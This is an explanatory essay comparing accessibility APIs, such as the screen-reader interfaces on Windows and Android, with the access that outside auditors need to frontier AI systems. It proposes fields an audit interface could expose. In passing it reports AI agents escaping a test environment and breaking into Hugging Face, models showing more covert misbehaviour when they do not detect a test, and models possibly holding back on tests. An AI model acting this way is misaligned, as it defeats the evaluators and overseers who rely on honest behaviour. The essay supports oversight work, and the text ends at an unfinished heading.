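# Accessibility APIs as a Model for Mandated Audit Access to AI Systems

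## What accessibility APIs and AI audits are, and how they compare

An application programming interface (API) is a fixed set of requests that one program can make of another. An accessibility API is an operating-system interface through which an application reports its buttons, text and other elements to assistive technology, the tools disabled people use to operate software. The most important of these tools here is the screen reader, which turns what an interface shows into speech or braille. An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, to find out whether the company's claims are true or whether it meets some standard. In both cases, one party holds information that another needs and has to provide it in a usable form. Windows has had an accessibility API since Windows 95, according to the University of Washington, whereas outside audits of the most advanced AI systems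 are only a few years old. If the two cases are similar enough, people who want the law to guarantee access for auditors can learn from the long record of accessibility APIs.

### How a screen reader reads an application

A screen reader works from a description that the application supplies. That description is the accessibility tree: a structured list of the elements in the interface, each with its role (what kind of thing it is), its name, its state and the actions a user can take on it. Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, in *The Accessibility Tree*, Google's guide for web developers, break the exchange into four steps:

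1. The application makes a description of its interface available through the accessibility API.
2. The screen reader turns the description into another kind of interface, usually a spoken one.
3. The screen reader gives the user a way to act, for example a key that stands in for a mouse click.
4. The screen reader relays the action to the application through the same API, and the application carries it out.

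On the web, the browser does the application's part of this work by building the tree from the page and passing the user's actions back to the page.

Suppose a shop's checkout window has a standard button marked "Pay". Apple's *Accessibility Objects and the Accessibility Hierarchy* describes the requests a screen reader would make on a Mac, in a version of the API that Apple has since replaced. The screen reader starts at the top of the tree, where it requests the application's children and gets back the windows and the menu bar. It then requests the checkout window's children, and so on down to the button. There it requests a list of the button's attributes, and then their values. The role is "button", the title is "Pay" and the enabled attribute is "yes". One more request returns the list of actions, which for this button contains only "press".

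The user hears something like "Pay, button". When the user hits the key that stands for a click, the screen reader sends a request to perform "press", and the application takes the payment as it would after a mouse click. The action is called "press" whatever the button does, so a screen reader can work the buttons in any program without knowing what they are for. Windows works the same way. A button there should support what Microsoft's *UI Automation Specification* calls the Invoke pattern, which represents the click.

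The programmer who wrote the checkout did almost nothing to make this happen. Apple's *Enhancing the Accessibility of Standard AppKit Controls* explains that a standard button's label defaults to its title, so in many cases the programmer has nothing more to do. Microsoft likewise supplies the accessibility code for the standard Windows controls.

Now suppose the designer wants a more striking button, so the programmer draws a coloured shape with the word "Pay" in it and writes code to detect clicks in that area. Sighted customers see a button, but the accessibility tree has no entry for it. Apple's older API treated custom-drawn views as "ignored" by default, and screen readers got no report of them until the programmer changed the setting. Web pages had the same gap. In *Making canvas content accessible*, written for Windows 8, Microsoft warned developers that HTML5 had no way to expose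 what a page draws on a canvas, the element for free drawing.

Some failures are only partial. Apple notes that the user may hear only "button" if a standard button shows a printer icon and the programmer adds no description. Microsoft's *UI Automation Providers Overview* describes a custom Windows control with no accessibility code as "largely opaque", because it provides little beyond basic facts such as its position.

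The developer can repair the drawn button by attaching a role and a name by hand. On the web, developers do this with ARIA, a set of labels added to the page's code. *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.2* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, requires browsers in most cases to report the role the developer declared, even where the underlying element is of another kind. This is reasonable because developers often build one sort of control out of another. But it means that the tree contains what the developer declared, and nothing in the exchange compares those declarations with the screen. A screen reader could announce a payment button as "Cancel". The main alternative to trusting the developer was the off-screen model, in which a screen reader intercepted drawing commands and used them to reconstruct the screen.

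### What an AI audit is and who performs one

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An audit aims to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets applicable standards, or both. The definition covers verification and evaluation. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures properties of a system or organisation, such as whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

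The conclusions an auditor can draw depend heavily on what the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues give two examples. After three weeks of querying a system, an auditor might report finding no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. After several months with internal material, an auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Readers would learn very little from the three-week audit about whether the company keeps its promises.

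*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who work for the organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more broadly, for any independent outsider. Here, "evaluator" means anyone outside the company who tests its systems or checks its claims. As of January 2026, the field consisted of a few specialised private organisations, among them METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) lists quite different proposals for expanding the field: private bodies that would certify models,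 a government body that would approve systems before release, and evaluators embedded inside the companies. It also warns that a badly designed scheme could do more to protect AI companies than people.

The main argument for outside auditors is that developers have a conflict of interest. A developer is trying to build more capable systems before its competitors do, and it also judges whether those systems are too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues argue that this pressures safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early.

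### The four kinds of access

Brundage and colleagues sort access into four kinds.

| Kind of access | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs to the system and analyse its outputs |
| Grey-box | A partial view of how the system works, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), the probabilities behind its choice of words, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output) |
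| White-box | All activations, the model's architecture, and its weights (the numbers that training has set) |
| Outside-the-box | Material and powers around the model: training data and details, source code, documentation, logs, organisational records, versions with few safeguards, and the ability to train the model further |

Grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate from this scale. An evaluator might read a company's source code and incident reports without seeing the weights. Usage varies on where training data belongs, and the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it under white-box access. The division in the table is more useful for writing a law, because a company can hand over documents and refuse access to the model's internals, or the other way round.

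Developers have mostly decided how much of this an evaluator receives. At the start of 2024, developers ran most evaluations of proprietary systems themselves, and some had voluntarily given outside auditors black-box access, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Two years later, Brundage and colleagues still found access "dependent on developer discretion". Many evaluators used the public API or had brief access to a model before release, rarely starting more than a few weeks ahead. METR, Apollo Research and the two government institutes had somewhat deeper access in pilot projects, including to chains of thought, versions with fewer safeguards and a limited amount of internal documentation. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or a model's internals.

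This changed little after a serious incident in 2026, when autonomous agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

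Cen and Alur list trade secrets, privacy and security as reasons for companies to limit access. Goyal and colleagues add that outsiders can use even ordinary API access to work out a model's characteristics or copy its abilities into another model. People disagree about how much access an audit needs, though Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum.

### The comparison, role by role

People who write about AI audits usually look to other industries for models. Brundage and colleagues draw on food and product testing, aviation, financial auditing and penetration testing (hired experts attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses). Cen and Alur use the car industry. No published work appears to compare AI audits with accessibility APIs, so the comparison here combines separate records of the two, and its conclusions are arguments by analogy.

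**Platform maker and standards body.** Microsoft, Apple and Google each define an accessibility API for their own operating systems. W3C publishes the document that maps web content onto those APIs, and staff of all three companies help to maintain it. A plain button, for example, maps to the role "push button" in Microsoft's older API and on Linux, "Button" in Microsoft's newer API, and "AXButton" in Apple's. The Android entry is still "TBD" in the April 2026 draft, so even the mature case has gaps. AI audits have no counterpart to any of this. Standards are at an early stage, and evaluators typically work under confidential contracts written for each audit. There is also no independent platform maker between the developer and the evaluator. A shop that writes a checkout program for Windows relies on an interface that Microsoft designed, whereas an AI developer usually runs the API through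 which the evaluator sends queries.

**Application developer and AI developer.** Both have to describe a product they know to someone who cannot see inside it. The application developer has the easier task, because it knows that the "Pay" button takes payments and the operating system fills in most of the description. An AI developer may not fully understand the risks of its own system, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so even an honest and diligent company could leave a good deal out. An application developer who leaves the accessibility tree incomplete has usually just neglected it, since a shop earns nothing from a blind customer who cannot pay. An AI developer, however, may gain from hiding something. For example, a company with a dangerous test result and a release date has an obvious reason to withhold the result. Goyal and colleagues cite several studies showing that an audited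 party can manipulate the evidence it hands over.

A screen reader and an AI evaluator both query a system through an interface and pass on the answers to people who could not have queried it themselves. The University of Washington explains that a common API lets makers of assistive technology support many applications without custom programming for each. Evaluators have no equivalent interface that works across AI systems, so they must negotiate access with every developer. They must also judge whether the answers are true, which a screen reader does not do. If a payment button is labelled "Cancel", the screen reader will read out "Cancel".

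The analogy is weakest for the people the information is meant for, who are blind users in one case and the public in the other. A blind customer who hears "button" with no name, or who reaches the end of the checkout and finds no way to pay, knows that something is wrong and can complain. Members of the public who read an audit report get no comparable signal, because the report may look complete even if the developer withheld a test result from the evaluator.

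The accessibility record is relevant to two questions about AI audits. The first is how to design the interface, including what it should carry, who should build it, how anyone can check it, and how to keep it from leaking secrets. The second is what makes developers supply the information, which a good design does not settle. According to a University of Washington page updated in February 2025, many popular applications do not support Microsoft's first accessibility API.

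## How accessibility APIs came about and why many applications left them empty

Text-based systems such as DOS kept the characters on the screen in an area of memory called the display buffer. A screen reader could easily read them from there, without any work by the companies that made the programs. Chong (1998), in *Microsoft Promotes Accessibility*, a report for the National Federation of the Blind, recalls that this worked well with popular programs such as WordPerfect. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, it let blind people take jobs that involved using a computer most of the day, where paying a sighted person to read the screen would have cost too much.

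Graphical interfaces ended this because their display buffers hold coloured dots. The word "Pay" on a button is stored there only as a pattern of dots, so a program that searches the buffer for letters will not find any.

### The off-screen model

The first solution did not need any help from applications either. In 1989 a company called Berkeley Systems developed outSPOKEN, a screen reader for the Macintosh that built its own copy of the screen as a database. This was the off-screen model. Schwerdtfeger (1991), in *Making the GUI Talk*, explains the technique from the point of view of a programmer on a similar project at IBM. An application that wants to show text has to call the operating system's drawing functions, so the screen reader places its own code between the two. Schwerdtfeger follows the words "Hello World" through IBM's OS/2 system:

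1. The application calls a standard function to put the words in a window, which leads to a call to the low-level graphics engine.
2. The screen reader's code, hooked into that call, passes the same details to a matching function of its own.
3. The matching function queries the system for the font and the visible part of the window, and works out the colours.
4. It creates a database record with the text, its font, colour and spacing, and the rectangle it occupies. It cuts off any text outside the visible area, as the graphics engine does.
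5. It adds the window's identifier and merges the record with other text on the same line of the screen.
6. It notifies the screen reader, which can speak the words at the user's next keystroke.

On Unix computers, applications send their drawing requests to a separate program, the X server. The screen reader intercepted these requests by changing the address they were sent to, so that it received them first.

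The screen reader then had to update the database whenever the screen changed. When a drop-down menu opens, for example, the system saves the pixels underneath and restores them when the menu closes. The screen reader had to remove the matching text from the database and then restore it, or it would have read out words that were no longer visible. It also had to track the cursor and identify icons, including push buttons and check boxes.

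An off-screen model could contain only what the drawing calls revealed. Schwerdtfeger warned that users would have trouble with drawing programs such as CorelDraw, which had no way to describe their pictures, and with programs that built letters out of lines. If an application draws the word on the hand-drawn "Pay" button as text, the model will contain the word, but perhaps nothing to show that it belongs to a button. If the application draws the letters as lines, the model will contain the word only if the screen reader can recognise letters by their shape.

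Upkeep was the larger problem. The screen reader needed a profile for each application, with instructions on what to read out, and a profile could fail when the user resized a window and some of the text disappeared. AccessWorld's *What are "Standard Controls?"* (2000) explains that screen reader makers typically wrote special code for each program, and that the program's next version easily broke it. The hooks also differed between operating systems. Schwerdtfeger called writing them a very large undertaking and wanted the makers of graphical systems to provide them.

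### Windows and the 1995 summit

Microsoft released the first version of Windows in 1985, but the first Windows screen reader didn't come out until 1992, from a company called Syntha-Voice that had little help from Microsoft. By then many employers were moving from DOS to Windows, and Chong describes blind employees who lost access and became less productive as their sighted colleagues got better tools. Greg Lowney, who directed Microsoft's accessibility work, responded to complaints in a 1993 message to blind computer users. Lowney agreed that the company had earned much of the criticism because it had promoted a graphical system without making sure that blind people could use it, and wrote that the results had been "disastrous for many people".

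As the release of Windows 95 approached, blindness organisations, state agencies and the National Council on Disability, a US government body, put growing pressure on Microsoft. Massachusetts and Missouri warned that they might refuse to buy the new system. In July 1995, just before the release, Microsoft held a summit with disability advocates and makers of assistive technology. It presented a company accessibility policy and began to talk openly about software that would help assistive technology get information from Windows and its applications. AccessWorld credits the pressure for the change. Chong was more sceptical of Microsoft but also dates the first small steps to this summit.

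### Microsoft Active Accessibility

The promised software was Microsoft Active Accessibility (MSAA). Version 1.0 came out in May 1997, nearly two years after Windows 95. Windows 95 users had to download it or get it with their screen reader, but Microsoft included it with Windows 98 and later versions.

With MSAA, the application itself reported each element's name, type, location and state, so the screen reader no longer had to work them out from drawing commands. The screen reader could also tell which button in a dialogue box was the default, and it received a notice when an element appeared, moved or disappeared. In a statement quoted in *Microsoft makes Windows 95 apps more accessible* (Bellinger, 1997), Microsoft expected any screen reader to work with any program that supported MSAA, "even if they were never tested together before".

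This depended on application developers, and Microsoft's rules for them were limited. Companies that wanted the Windows logo on their packaging now had to offer keyboard access to every feature, respect the user's colour and size settings, and reveal which element had the keyboard focus. Bellinger's list of requirements does not include supporting MSAA or giving each control a name.

Blind people could use Internet Explorer 3.02 but not version 4.0, which Microsoft released in the autumn of 1997. Microsoft quickly followed with version 4.01, but existing screen readers could not work with that either, because Microsoft had significantly changed MSAA. In a February 1998 speech to employees and advocates, Bill Gates, then the company's chief executive, admitted that version 4.0 had been a step backward. Version 5.0 eventually restored access.

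Even in programs that supported it, MSAA covered only part of what users needed. WebbIE's *A political history of Windows accessibility standards*, written in 2018 by someone who had worked on screen readers, describes it as fine for buttons, text boxes and check boxes but too limited for web pages or the document area in Word. A screen reader can describe a button with little more than a name and a state, but someone reading a document also needs to know which words are headings, bold or selected. Bloor Research's *IAccessible2 Open Standard for Assistive Technology* gives the example of a heading set in bold on its own line, which sighted readers recognise at once but a screen reader could not distinguish from any other highlighted text. In 2000 Microsoft was still planning to add information about bold, underlined and selected text.

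### How screen readers got at documents and web pages

Screen reader makers found other ways to get this information. Word, Excel and some other applications had object models, interfaces through which another program can examine their contents, and screen readers began to use them. AccessWorld noted in 2000 that each application's object model was different, that many applications had none, and that a company might not publish the specification. A screen reader maker again had to write separate code for each important program.

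JAWS and Window-Eyes, the two leading screen readers, did something similar for the web in 1999. They took all of a page's code from Internet Explorer and interpreted it themselves, according to Zehe, an accessibility engineer at Mozilla. Users could then read a copy of the page like a word-processor document, with links and form fields announced along the way. They could also list all the links, and later jump to the next heading by pressing a key such as H. This worked well while pages were mostly static, but once sites such as Twitter began to change as people read them, the screen reader had to keep rebuilding its copy.

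The method lasted because it was fast. Screen readers on Windows could run part of their own code inside the browser and copy a page in under a second. Zehe estimated that querying the browser from outside took 12 to 50 times as long, so the same page might have needed 12 to more than 40 seconds. But a crash in either program could bring down the other, and running code inside another program raised security concerns.

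By the mid-2000s there were two proposals for a better API. Microsoft introduced UI Automation in 2005 to make up for what MSAA lacked. IBM instead added the missing features to MSAA and called the result IAccessible2.

Accounts of IBM's motives differ. WebbIE calls IAccessible2 a competing standard that IBM and Sun created to stop Microsoft from owning the accessibility API on Windows. According to Bloor Research, screen readers needed richer information, and only Microsoft could extend MSAA. Zehe writes that Firefox already had all the information about a page, so its developers saw no reason for screen readers to interpret the code again and added what was missing to MSAA instead of devising a new API. These explanations could all be true. Application developers were left with three accessibility APIs on Windows.

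### Was UI Automation slow to spread inside Microsoft?

WebbIE claims that almost nobody adopted UI Automation properly, not even Microsoft. The writer assumes internal politics kept Office from doing so. Internet Explorer did not adopt it properly because Microsoft had stopped developing the browser.

Zehe's account supports the claim about the browser. Microsoft began to describe web content through UI Automation when it built Edge, the successor to Internet Explorer, which came out in 2015. *Accessibility on Windows and Linux* (Ramji, 2007), a post on Microsoft's site, also describes MSAA as still a core part of Windows two years after UI Automation appeared. WebbIE's explanation is less certain, since Bloor Research mentions changes that screen readers had needed for Internet Explorer 7, so Microsoft had evidently resumed releasing new versions. Only WebbIE supports the claim about Office,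 but it is plausible because screen reader makers were already complaining in 2000 that Microsoft used MSAA inconsistently across its own products.

Legal restrictions do not explain the slow start, at least after 2007. Ramji's post announced that Microsoft was opening the specification to everyone, with an irrevocable pledge on its patents, and that Novell would build a Linux version.

### How many controls have no description

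Researchers have mostly measured empty accessibility trees on Android, where they can run thousands of free apps and count the gaps. As on a Mac, a button that shows only a picture needs a description from the developer. Without one, Android's screen reader, TalkBack, announces something like "Unlabeled, Button".

Ross, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Epidemiology-inspired Large-scale Analysis of Android App Accessibility*, tested 9,999 free apps for missing labels and six other barriers. *Unblind Your Apps* (2020) covers a slightly larger set of apps from Google's app store. Fok, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Analysis of Missing Label Accessibility Failures in Android Apps*, followed 312 popular apps for 16 months. Most recently, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined 17.4 million elements in two collections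 of app screens. About two million of those elements needed a description.

| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share without a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 9,999 apps, 2017 data | Image buttons | 53% |
| | | Clickable images | 86% |
| | | Floating action buttons (icons for a screen's main action) | 93% |
| *Unblind Your Apps* | 10,408 apps | Apps with at least one unlabelled image-based button | More than 77% of apps |
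| Fok and colleagues | 312 apps, 2019 to 2021 | All image-based elements | 55.6% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | More than 9,300 apps, 2017 data | All elements that need a description | 82% |
| | About 700 apps, 2024 data | All elements that need a description | 43% |

The rates vary partly because the researchers counted different things. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's figures are upper limits, since their method cannot distinguish a meaningful picture from a decorative one that needs no description. Fok and colleagues' figure is probably too low for Android as a whole, because they excluded apps that gave screen readers no usable tree.

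The difference between 82% and 43% does not show that apps improved by that much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that the 2024 collection contains a narrower set of apps, chosen for demonstrating tasks and probably better maintained. Their 2017 data is the collection that Ross and colleagues had used, so they measured the same apps a second time. The results are close. Ross and colleagues found that 92% of ordinary images that depended on a description had none, and the newer figure for images is 90%.

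Fok and colleagues have better evidence on change, because they checked the same apps month after month. They found no measurable improvement overall between December 2019 and March 2021. The missing-label rate for image buttons fell from 47% to 39%, but the rate for other images, which were more than twice as common, did not improve. New elements were about as likely to lack a label as old ones.

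The missing labels often affect important functions. Fok and colleagues found that, in an average app, 8.8% of the screens could be reached only by going through at least one unlabelled element. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the worst coverage among text fields, check boxes and other input controls, where a customer might enter a card number. Only 27% of the input controls in the 2024 collection had a description, or 31% if the grey hint text inside a field counts as a name. These studies cover only Android, so they do not show whether iPhone apps are better.

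### Why developers left the tree empty

According to AccessWorld, programmers sometimes used custom controls because no standard control did what they wanted, and sometimes because the custom ones came with their programming tool or a package they had bought. Some screen readers let users work around these controls, for instance by setting JAWS to treat a "ThunderListBox" as a list box, but this took skill and did not always work.

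On Android, the tool used to build an app can leave the whole app empty to a screen reader. In 791 of the 9,999 apps that Ross and colleagues tested, TalkBack, Android's screen reader, found an average of at most one element per screen. Many of these apps were built with game engines or with tools for building one app for several operating systems. Every element the researchers identified as coming from Unity, a popular game engine, was in an app with this problem.

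**Competing standards and weak tools.** Indika, Kazman and Peruma surveyed 110 app developers in 43 countries for *Practitioner Views on Mobile App Accessibility* (2026). The difficulty developers mentioned most often, in 17 answers, was the limits of the APIs and programming frameworks they had to use. In nine answers, they mentioned differences between devices and between operating system versions. An accessibility feature that works on one version of Android may fail on another.

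**Cost and time.** Fourteen answers in the same survey mentioned a lack of time, money or interest from employers. Lowney said in 1997 that accessibility features were relatively cheap to add early in the design, but only nine of Indika and colleagues' respondents said they considered accessibility from the start of a project. Microsoft's programmers told advocates in 1998 that old code was difficult to fix, and that even a good idea might take 18 months to reach users.

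**Ignorance.** AccessWorld wrote in 2000 that most commercial developers were "substantially ignorant of the existence of computer users with visual impairments". *Accessibility Issues in Android Apps* (Alshayban, Ahmed and Malek, 2020) surveyed 66 practitioners and found that developers were still largely unaware of accessibility principles and testing tools. Ross and colleagues found code examples in Android's general developer guides that produced unlabelled buttons, so programmers who copied them would also have produced unlabelled buttons.

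Ignorance is only part of the explanation. All 110 respondents to Indika and colleagues' survey rated accessibility as at least slightly important, and 94 knew at least one set of guidelines, yet only 53 said they had made an app work with a screen reader. The survey may overstate awareness, since the researchers invited 720 people and those who cared about accessibility were probably more likely to answer. Some apps also show that their developers had partial knowledge of labelling. In March 2020, the developers of the FOX Now television app labelled four buttons in its navigation bar but left two others on the same screen unlabelled.

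An unlabelled button looks and works normally for anyone who can see it. Android's standard checking tool warned about missing labels, but developers could still build and release the app. The version that Ross and colleagues examined gave no warning for floating action buttons, which had the worst rate in the table.

Customers do not alert developers to the problem either. In the 2017 collection, apps rated above 4.5 stars had descriptions on 17.6% of the elements that needed them, compared with 19.4% for apps rated below 3.5. The likely reason, according to Alshayban and colleagues, is that disabled users are too few to affect an app's rating. Fok and colleagues found no link between downloads and missing labels among apps with fewer than 500 million downloads.

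This last cause probably matters most, because a developer who never notices the failure has little reason to deal with the others. Fok and colleagues compared apps from six large companies, all of which could afford to label their buttons. Google and Microsoft had significantly lower failure rates than Adobe, Amazon, Facebook and Yahoo. Google and Microsoft also maintain their own accessibility APIs, so they may have more staff who would notice a missing label. Other companies may not act until someone outside the company demands it. Of the ten respondents in Indika and colleagues' study who had added no accessibility features to their mobile apps, four said nobody had required any.

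### Defaults, and specifications that nobody used

Labels were rarely missing where the app's developer did not have to write them. Ross and colleagues found that only 1% of standard text elements had no label, because TalkBack can read the text itself. Among ready-made buttons from other companies, four of 309 Facebook login buttons and none of 687 Google+ buttons lacked a label. The wording was nearly the same from app to app, which suggests that Facebook and Google wrote the labels and app developers left them unchanged. Where developers had to write the labels themselves, as with ordinary image buttons, about half were missing.

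An audit interface would probably have similar gaps. AI developers could easily supply what their software already records, such as logs, but anything written specially for the audit would be less reliable. However, there are only a few developers of the most advanced AI systems, compared with more than two million mobile apps, so evaluators could check each developer for gaps.

UI Automation was a better specification, but it went unused for years. Screen reader makers had already written code to get the contents of Office and Internet Explorer, so they gained little by switching. According to WebbIE, some also had a commercial reason not to mind, since an expensive screen reader with special code for many programs was worth more if the common standard failed. Application developers had little reason to support an API that screen readers did not rely on.

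IAccessible2 launched with support from both screen reader makers and application developers. IBM had worked closely with the makers of JAWS and Window-Eyes, and Mozilla was among the first backers. Microsoft later gave screen reader makers a strong reason to use UI Automation when it stopped letting screen readers access the raw code of web pages in Edge. The equivalent for AI audits would be for evaluators to build and use their tools while the interface is still in development, so that developers learn early if something is missing.

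AI agents have recently begun using accessibility trees too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took their data from collections that AI researchers use to train agents to operate phones, and many of these agents navigate an app by reading its accessibility tree. This gives a well-funded industry a reason to want complete descriptions. Some newer agents work from screen images instead, partly because the trees have so many gaps.

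## Choosing what an audit interface must expose

Accessibility APIs use the same short list for every application because nothing in it depends on what the application is for. Besides role, name, state and actions, W3C includes values and events, such as a change in text. US federal rules contain a similar list. According to Corada's *502.3 Accessibility Services*, they require an element's role, states, properties, boundary, name and description to be "programmatically determinable", so that another program can read them without guessing. They also cover changing values, performing actions and sending notices of events.

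A list can also be too short, as MSAA's was for formatted documents. Web standards allow for gaps by requiring the browser to pass a role on as text when the operating system's API has no entry for that role but can carry text.

An equivalent list for AI systems would need fields that any developer can fill in and that evaluators need whatever the system does. Current rules are much vaguer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient" technical access. Neither explains which access each kind of test needs, nor does legal wording such as "reasonably necessary".

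### Why outputs alone are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued in 2024 that the access auditors then had could not support a rigorous audit. An AI system accepts so many possible inputs that evaluators can try only a tiny share and must guess which ones matter. Their tests can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of clean results can prove that there are none without further assumptions. Black-box tests had already proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round a system's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave).

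Access to internals gives evaluators better ways to search for failures. One is to use gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Evaluators can then calculate which change would bring the system closer to a failure, instead of trying changes at random. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 without access to either model's internals. They used the internals of an open model to build an attack, then tried the same input on the closed models.

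The 2024 paper also gives the example of an evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With outputs alone, the evaluator can only collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to internals also lets the evaluator train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a collection of conversations. A successful classifier doesn't show that the model panders, though, because a model could represent a user's politics internally and still answer everyone alike. The paper acknowledges that methods for reading internals are imperfect.

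Cen and Alur defend black-box access as a minimum. It works the same way whatever is inside the system, and they argue that its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. They do not settle when an audit needs more access.

Their point about faithfulness has become harder to defend, because recent models sometimes behave differently when a task looks like a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who saw only outputs could not have discovered this. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from wider access, but it is hard to explain why the two edits moved the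 rate in opposite directions if the passages made no difference.

### Sorting access into levels

Charnock and colleagues divide what an evaluator receives into model access, information about the model, and time. They then combine these into three levels:

- **Level 1** gives black-box access, including the model's reasoning text, a version without safety training and the ability to switch off filters. The evaluator also gets the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a list of safeguards and at least 20 working days.
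- **Level 2** adds token probabilities, the filters' responses, the settings for tools, a detailed description of the developer's own test methods, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's data.
- **Level 3** adds full access to activations and gradients, complete internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data and more than 20 working days.

They consider level 2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. But in January 2026, many evaluators did not get even the time that level 1 requires. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

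The levels make evaluations easier to compare, but they would be difficult to write into law. Charnock and colleagues count reasoning text as black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. A law requiring "black-box access" might or might not cover reasoning text, depending on which definition a court adopted. The levels also bundle kinds of access that a particular audit may not need together. An evaluator who needs activations from one layer would have to ask for level 3, which also includes training data and internal reports that the developer has other reasons to withhold. A law that listed each field separately would avoid both problems.

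### A worked specification

The specification below is a worked example based on what evaluators have asked for. No standards body has adopted it.

| Field | What the developer delivers | Audit question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity and version | An identifier for the exact model, and continued access to that version after a newer one replaces it | Is this the model that the public uses, and can someone else repeat the test? |
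| Inputs and outputs | The ability to send any input, in large numbers, and the complete output | What does the system do, and how often does it fail? |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the output, and of the likeliest alternatives | How likely is a rare but harmful answer? |
| Activations | The values at layers the evaluator chooses, and the ability to alter them | Did the reported answer really come from this input? Are there signs of a lie, or of behaviour that changes under test? |
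| Reasoning text | The full text instead of a summary, and the ability to edit it and let the model continue | Did the model fail at a task or hold back? |
| System prompt | The complete text | Does a refusal come from the model or from its instructions? |
| Tool-call logs | Each request the model made to another program, with the time and the result | What did the system do outside the conversation, and did it have permission? |
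| Safeguard settings | Which filters are on, how each one classified an input, a way to turn them off, and a version without safety training | Is the model unable to do harm, or does a filter stop it? |
| Notice of changes | A dated message whenever the developer changes the model, system prompt, tools or safeguards | Does the last audit's conclusion still hold? |

Several fields have a close equivalent in accessibility. The model's identity and version correspond to an element's name, the safeguard settings to a state such as "checked" or "disabled", and a notice of changes to an event. Token probabilities and activations have no equivalent, because a screen reader never needs to inspect an application's internals to determine whether a button works. Altering activations or editing reasoning text also goes well beyond pressing a button, but evaluators could not have run the o3 experiment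 without that ability.

Refusals show most clearly why an audit interface needs separate fields. Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot for help breaking into a computer network, and it replies that it can't help. That reply has at least five possible explanations. A filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. The system prompt may forbid the subject. The model may have refused because of its safety training, or it may lack the knowledge. It may also be able to answer but not do so because the request looks like a test.

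The evaluator would see much the same output in all five cases but should draw different conclusions. For example, if only a filter blocks the answer, someone who steals the model can run it without the filter. The safeguard settings and the system prompt would show whether either of the first two explanations is correct. The version without safety training would help to distinguish a refusal from a lack of knowledge. To tell whether the model was holding back, the evaluator would need the reasoning text and probably the activations, because the text can leave things out. In tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the reasoning text mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, while analysis of the internals found signs of it 6.5% of the time, according to Apollo Research.

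Token probabilities mainly save evaluators effort. Suppose a model would give a harmful one-word answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who sees only outputs would need several thousand attempts to measure that rate, while one who also sees the probabilities could read it off after a single attempt. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer who can give evaluators little time could partly compensate by sharing token probabilities, since evaluators would need fewer samples for a reliable result.

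The version and change fields help an evaluator see when a finding may no longer apply, though they are easy to overlook because they don't show how a model works. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. That requires someone to tell the evaluator about the change. A model can also change considerably in the 20 working days before its release, so the evaluator may have tested a version the public never uses.

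Tool-call logs have the least research behind them. They matter most for agents, which act through other programs. Someone investigating the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, would have needed to know which commands the agents ran, and the agents' final answers might have shown very little of this.

The specification leaves out some things that evaluators want. Developers can hand over training data and internal test reports as documents, without a live interface. Fine-tuning is harder to place because it changes the model. Evaluators use it to find out whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it, and Apollo counts it among its minimum requirements. A law could grant fine-tuning access as a separate right. Every extra field increases the risk of leaks, which RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* addresses with a matrix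 of access and risk.

Any fixed list of required access will go out of date. Apollo proposes parity, meaning that if a developer's own staff used some kind of access in their tests, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This rule would cover new methods without a change in the law. The fixed list is still necessary as a minimum, because under parity alone a developer that tested very little would have to give outsiders very little access.

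### What each kind of access adds

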